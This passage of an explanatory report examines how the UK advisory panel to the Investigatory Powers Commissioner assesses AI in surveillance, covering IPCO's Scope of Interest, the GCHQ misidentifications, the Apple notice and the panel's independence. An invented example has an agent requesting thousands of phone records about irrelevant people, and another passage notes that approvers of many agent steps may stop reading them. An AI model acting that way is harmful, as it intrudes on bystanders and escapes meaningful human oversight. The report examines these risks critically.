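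The buyer can still answer the questions about operation and test the model on its own task, though this is harder than testing a classifier. If a model summarises 1,000 messages, it may leave out the important one or invent a meeting, and a count of flags would not reveal either error. The supplier may also update the model, so the panel's question about who is responsible for retraining and retesting matters more. The police already face these problems. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that forces are increasingly adopting large language models. The policy brief, which Calder co-wrote with three others, covers a workshop on how to evaluate such models for policing.

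Agents fit the stages less well. An agent chooses its next step, so it might search some messages, decide that one sender looks suspicious and request that person's phone records. Operation and exploitation then alternate within a single task. In the invented example, an agent that requested records for every flagged sender could make about 5,000 requests about irrelevant people under setting A. If a person first checked the flags without error, the agent would make at most 180 requests, all about senders of relevant messages.

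For agents, the panel's closing question about human judgement is probably the most useful one in the aid, but it leaves open how much judgement is enough. A person who approves the whole task at the start does not know what the agent will ask for, while a person who approves hundreds of separate steps may stop reading them. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO has found a related difficulty in data protection law. It is harder to establish what is "necessary" when the scope of an agent's activities is uncertain, and the many possible uses create pressure to define purposes broadly. The concept stage has the same weakness, because describing an agent's purpose as "supporting investigations" provides very little detail for answering the panel's other questions.

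### Has anyone used it?

No authority appears to have said publicly that it has used the aid. When Computer Weekly asked how the bodies IPCO oversees were using AI, Calder said the question was best put to those bodies. UKAuthority reported that the aid could have uses beyond investigatory powers, but gave no example.

For the police, the Responsible AI checklist has more official backing than the panel's aid. PROBabLE Futures, the research project behind the brief that Calder co-wrote, produced the checklist with the National Police Chiefs' Council. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*, dated October 2025, tells forces to read that guidance alongside the checklist, the council's AI playbook, covenant and strategy, and the college's own data ethics guidance, a list that omits the panel's aid. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* describes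 the checklist as embedded in procurement guidance and "increasingly a condition of funding". That gives forces a practical reason to complete it, and the aid offers no comparable incentive.

Public silence is weaker evidence about the intelligence agencies, because they disclose little about any of their AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report, had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what AI tools can do. Outsiders could not tell whether MI5 or GCHQ was using the panel's questions routinely or not at all.

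## What effect has the panel's advice on AI had, and is the panel independent enough?

The panel helped IPCO decide which uses of AI it should oversee, and this is the clearest public evidence that the panel's advice on AI has had an effect. There is much less evidence that the advice has changed an agency's actions or a judge's decisions. Critics doubt that a panel drawn partly from former intelligence and defence staff will press the agencies hard enough.

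### Advice on AI since 2019

In 2019 the panel advised on machine learning and on hashing, which turns a file into a short code so that a computer can recognise copies without anyone opening them. In 2022 Leveson asked the panel for advice on AI. Its other recorded AI work includes a three-level training programme, workshops at GCHQ and advice on automated speaker recognition. The public knows very little about this work beyond its subjects. No paper on the panel's publications list records what members told GCHQ or learned there.

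The panel's report for 2024, which IPCO printed in its annual report, is a little more specific. In April that year, members attended a technical meeting in Brussels of an international working group on oversight, and in June they presented to all IPCO staff. They also helped draft IPCO's Scope of Interest in AI, and gave continuing technical help on how to oversee public authorities that use AI and on how IPCO might use AI itself.

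That last item is odd, because Calder told Computer Weekly that IPCO's own use of AI lay outside the panel's remit. Both accounts may be accurate. Under the Act, the panel advises on technology that affects investigatory powers, and an office tool for sorting applications doesn't obviously qualify, but IPCO is still free to ask the panel's experts for informal help.

IPCO began looking at AI tools for its own work in late 2024. It says it will "keep a human in the loop" and will not hand its decisions to software. But it is under pressure to automate, because applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024, and it expected a further rise of 8–9% in 2025, on a smaller budget. If a tool summarised each application, a person would still decide, but might not see what the summary left out. It would help to know whether the panel has a formal role in checking such tools.

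### The Scope of Interest in AI

IPCO developed the Scope of Interest in 2024 and published it on 26 March 2025, three weeks before the panel's assessment aid. It is IPCO's own position, unlike the aid. A system may count as AI for IPCO's purposes if it operates autonomously, adapts in response to new information, or generates new outputs such as text, images or predictions. Read literally, "predictions" would include some quite simple statistical tools, which is probably sensible because a simple model can also flag the wrong person.

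IPCO is interested in four uses of such systems. The examples here are invented:

| Use of AI | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Supporting an application to use a power | A chatbot drafts the argument that a warrant is proportionate |
| Assisting with authorised activity | Software steers a hidden camera to follow a suspect |
| Analysing the data obtained | A classifier picks out messages for an analyst to read |
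| Managing retention, sharing or deletion | A tool decides which records an agency no longer needs |

The Scope also covers off-the-shelf products and AI features inside common software, which an authority may use without thinking of itself as having adopted AI. For example, a police force might have used the same program for years to examine seized phones when the supplier adds automatic image recognition in an update. The software would then sort through the photographs of everyone who appears on the phone, even though the force had bought nothing new.

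IPCO (2025) gives two main reasons for its interest in AI. AI may change how far an authority intrudes on the privacy of targets and bystanders, and it may increase the number of people an authority can investigate. The second concern is easy to miss when assessing warrants one at a time. Staff time has always limited surveillance. In the earlier invented example, one person needed about 26 days to review the messages that a classifier flagged. A language model could read them in minutes, and the force could open many more investigations, each proportionate when judged alone. UKAuthority reported that IPCO expects AI to affect intelligence work early and significantly, because that work largely consists of gathering and analysing information before acting on it.

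IPCO uses the Scope as the basis for "information gathering discussions" at inspections. Inspectors ask how an authority uses AI and identify the cases that fall under IPCO's oversight. This is a reasonable start, but it is still fact-finding. In its technology chapter for 2024, IPCO names no tool, reports no finding about one, and does not say how many inspections AI came up in. It also describes the Scope, not the panel's aid, as the framework that informs its inspections.

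### Does the advice change decisions?

The statistics on warrants are of little use for judging what effect the panel's advice has had. Judicial Commissioners considered more than 7,000 applications in 2024 and refused 13. Eight of the refusals concerned hacking into particular devices, and three concerned keeping legally privileged material. The commissioners also sought clarification from outside IPCO in 93 cases, and approved most of these after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. IPCO notes that commissioners may also discuss an application with its lawyers, its inspectors or the panel, but it does not count those discussions.

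These figures could easily fail to reflect good advice. Suppose a judge is considering a warrant to hack a suspect's laptop, and a panel member points out that the method would also copy the housemates' backups. The judge queries this, the agency narrows its plan, and the judge approves the warrant. The panel would have spared several people a serious intrusion, but the published figures would include only one more clarification and one more approval. Those figures would be equally consistent with nobody having consulted the panel all year.

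The Scope of Interest is better evidence, because it is a public document and IPCO has used it. But the claim that panel members helped draft it comes from the panel's own report. The Commissioner presumably agrees, since he published that report inside his own, but IPCO's chapter on the Scope doesn't mention the panel.

The panel's influence on the agencies is even harder to show, partly because IPCO itself can struggle to get things changed. In its report for 2025, IPCO said it was "very concerned" that GCHQ could not account for portable storage devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act. GCHQ estimated that the losses were in the thousands. Martin reported that the underlying issues had first come up several years earlier. GCHQ treated the problem as poor record-keeping and said it had acted on all the recommendations. In 2019, the panel had written about tracking copies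 of data, so a lack of advice was probably not the main obstacle.

The 2025 report also covers a failure much closer to the panel's work on AI. GCHQ looks for previously unknown people of intelligence interest, typically by analysing communications data. The unusual way one unnamed internet application worked made GCHQ's method unreliable, and in a small number of cases innocent people were suspected of terrorism-related crime. On five occasions, police or border officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, downloaded data from their devices and took their biometrics.

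Martin does not attribute these errors to AI, but they are the kind of harm that the panel's aid is meant to prevent, in which someone acts on the results of a method applied to data that don't behave as its designers assumed. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, which may be right about this particular application. Martin suggests that one possible cause was software that routes traffic through other users' devices. If so, the general risk was well known to computer scientists, and it would be fair to ask whether anyone had shown the panel the method.

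### Gaps in the Act

The panel's advice also has less effect where the law does not require anyone to make a decision. The double lock applies when an agency seeks a warrant. The Act does not appear to require separate approval when an agency applies a new AI tool to data it already holds lawfully, even if the tool reveals far more than the issuing minister or the judge expected. Inspectors may find the tool later, and the Scope of Interest should make that more likely, but by then the agency may have been using it for months.

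In its November 2026 study of AI in the intelligence agencies, the campaign group Privacy International concluded that the Act is out of date for surveillance that relies on AI, and that this puts people's rights at risk. It also found that agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The group wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

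The accompanying article, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, goes further and says the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". That seems too strong for data obtained under warrant, where the tests of necessity and proportionality still apply and IPCO can inspect what an agency does with the material. The claim is also hard to check because the agencies disclose so little. The narrower criticism of the Act is more convincing, since a ban would bind an agency, while the panel's aid only gives it questions to consider.

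The agencies' resources are growing too. In July 2025 the government gave the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests in start-up technology, another £330 million over four years. Only some of that will go to AI, but IPCO's whole budget is about £15 million a year. Leveson said in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* that the complexity of the work was "demanding greater technical expertise" as IPCO extended its oversight of AI. IPCO has also warned that further cuts could make its inspections, where it asks about AI, less frequent or less thorough.

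### The Apple notice

The best-known technical dispute under the Act is about encryption rather than AI, but it is a useful test of whether anyone consults the panel when the stakes are high. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had ordered Apple to provide access to data covered by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's iCloud files so that even Apple cannot read them. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to be able to assist with warrants. A Judicial Commissioner must approve such a notice before the Home Secretary gives it.

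Computer Weekly understands that nobody consulted the panel, but it did not get this confirmed on the record. Calder says that, in general, the panel rarely gets involved in the details of particular cases. IPCO would not confirm that a notice existed.

That refusal is now out of date. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected the government's argument that confirming the notice would damage national security, and confirmed that Apple had received one. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) calls this the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes. Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order* welcomed the ruling as the end of an unsupported claim of secrecy. Crucial parts of the case will still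 be heard in private, and confirming the notice does not establish whether the panel had any part in it.

If the magazine is right, the omission is hard to defend. Parliament created the panel to advise on how to use these powers with as little interference with privacy as possible, and a notice that weakens a widely used form of encryption raises that question. The Home Office and Apple could each supply technical arguments, but both had an interest in the outcome, and a judge could have asked the panel for advice independent of both. The panel can also volunteer advice, but only if somebody tells its members about the notice.

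### Careers, trust and secrecy

Critics of the panel's independence point first to some members' earlier careers in the defence industry and the intelligence services. Calder answers that members do not represent anyone. Former insiders also have a practical advantage, since they may know which system holds the data and when an answer is incomplete. A professor with no experience of GCHQ could spend much of their 20 days a year on the panel learning what to ask.

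Even in good faith, people who spent decades building or using surveillance systems may see as routine something that an outsider would question. Academics now make up a majority of the panel, which helps. The register of interests helps less, because it covers members' current work and funding, not habits formed in an earlier career. IPCO describes Duncan Attwell's former employer only as a large government agency, so the public cannot tell how close Attwell was to the bodies that IPCO oversees.

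A second criticism is about trust, which Calder says is how the panel gets access. Privacy International responded in Computer Weekly that oversight should "verify, not trust". The argument for Calder's approach is that agencies speak more openly to people they trust, and that a specialist who hears about a system early can influence its design. If trust fails, members can demand documents, a power they have not used.

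MI5's record supports the critics. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled, in a case brought by Liberty and Privacy International, that MI5 had held some data unlawfully for years. For much of that time ministers and judges were approving warrants on the understanding that proper safeguards existed. But panel members helped IPCO to inspect the computer environment in which MI5 had mishandled data obtained under warrant. The long inspections of 2019 also count in the panel's favour, because IPCO verified a good deal and the panel took part.

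In a more recent case, MI5 gave untrue evidence to the courts about one of its informants, known as Agent X. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the Commissioner's closed report went to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary, the High Court and the tribunal's president on 6 July 2026. The government received an open version two days later, and it is now in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. The case does not involve AI or the panel's advice, but it weakens the argument for relying on trust. If MI5 can give false evidence to a court, a visiting expert should see the test results before accepting an informal answer about an algorithm.

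Members could deal with much of this by routinely using their power to demand documents. If they asked for the test data and error logs behind every AI tool they examined, a request would no longer imply that they suspected anyone of lying. An agency might be slower to volunteer information, which is a real drawback, but the panel would have stronger evidence than an official's word.

Ian Brown, a researcher on technology policy, told Computer Weekly that there should be parliamentary hearings. Panel members could explain in public how they handle conflicts of interest, how often judges consult them and whether agencies follow their advice. They could say little in public about their advice on a particular system because of secrecy, but they could discuss it with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already takes evidence in private.

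Hearings would also address the panel's dependence on the Commissioner, which gets less attention than the members' old careers. The Commissioner appoints the panel, renews its chair's term and decides which of its papers the public may read. This dependence is mostly harmless when the panel advises a judge about GCHQ, since the Commissioner and the panel are both supposed to be checking the agency. It is more awkward when the panel advises on IPCO's own use of AI, because the Commissioner could withhold criticism of his own office.
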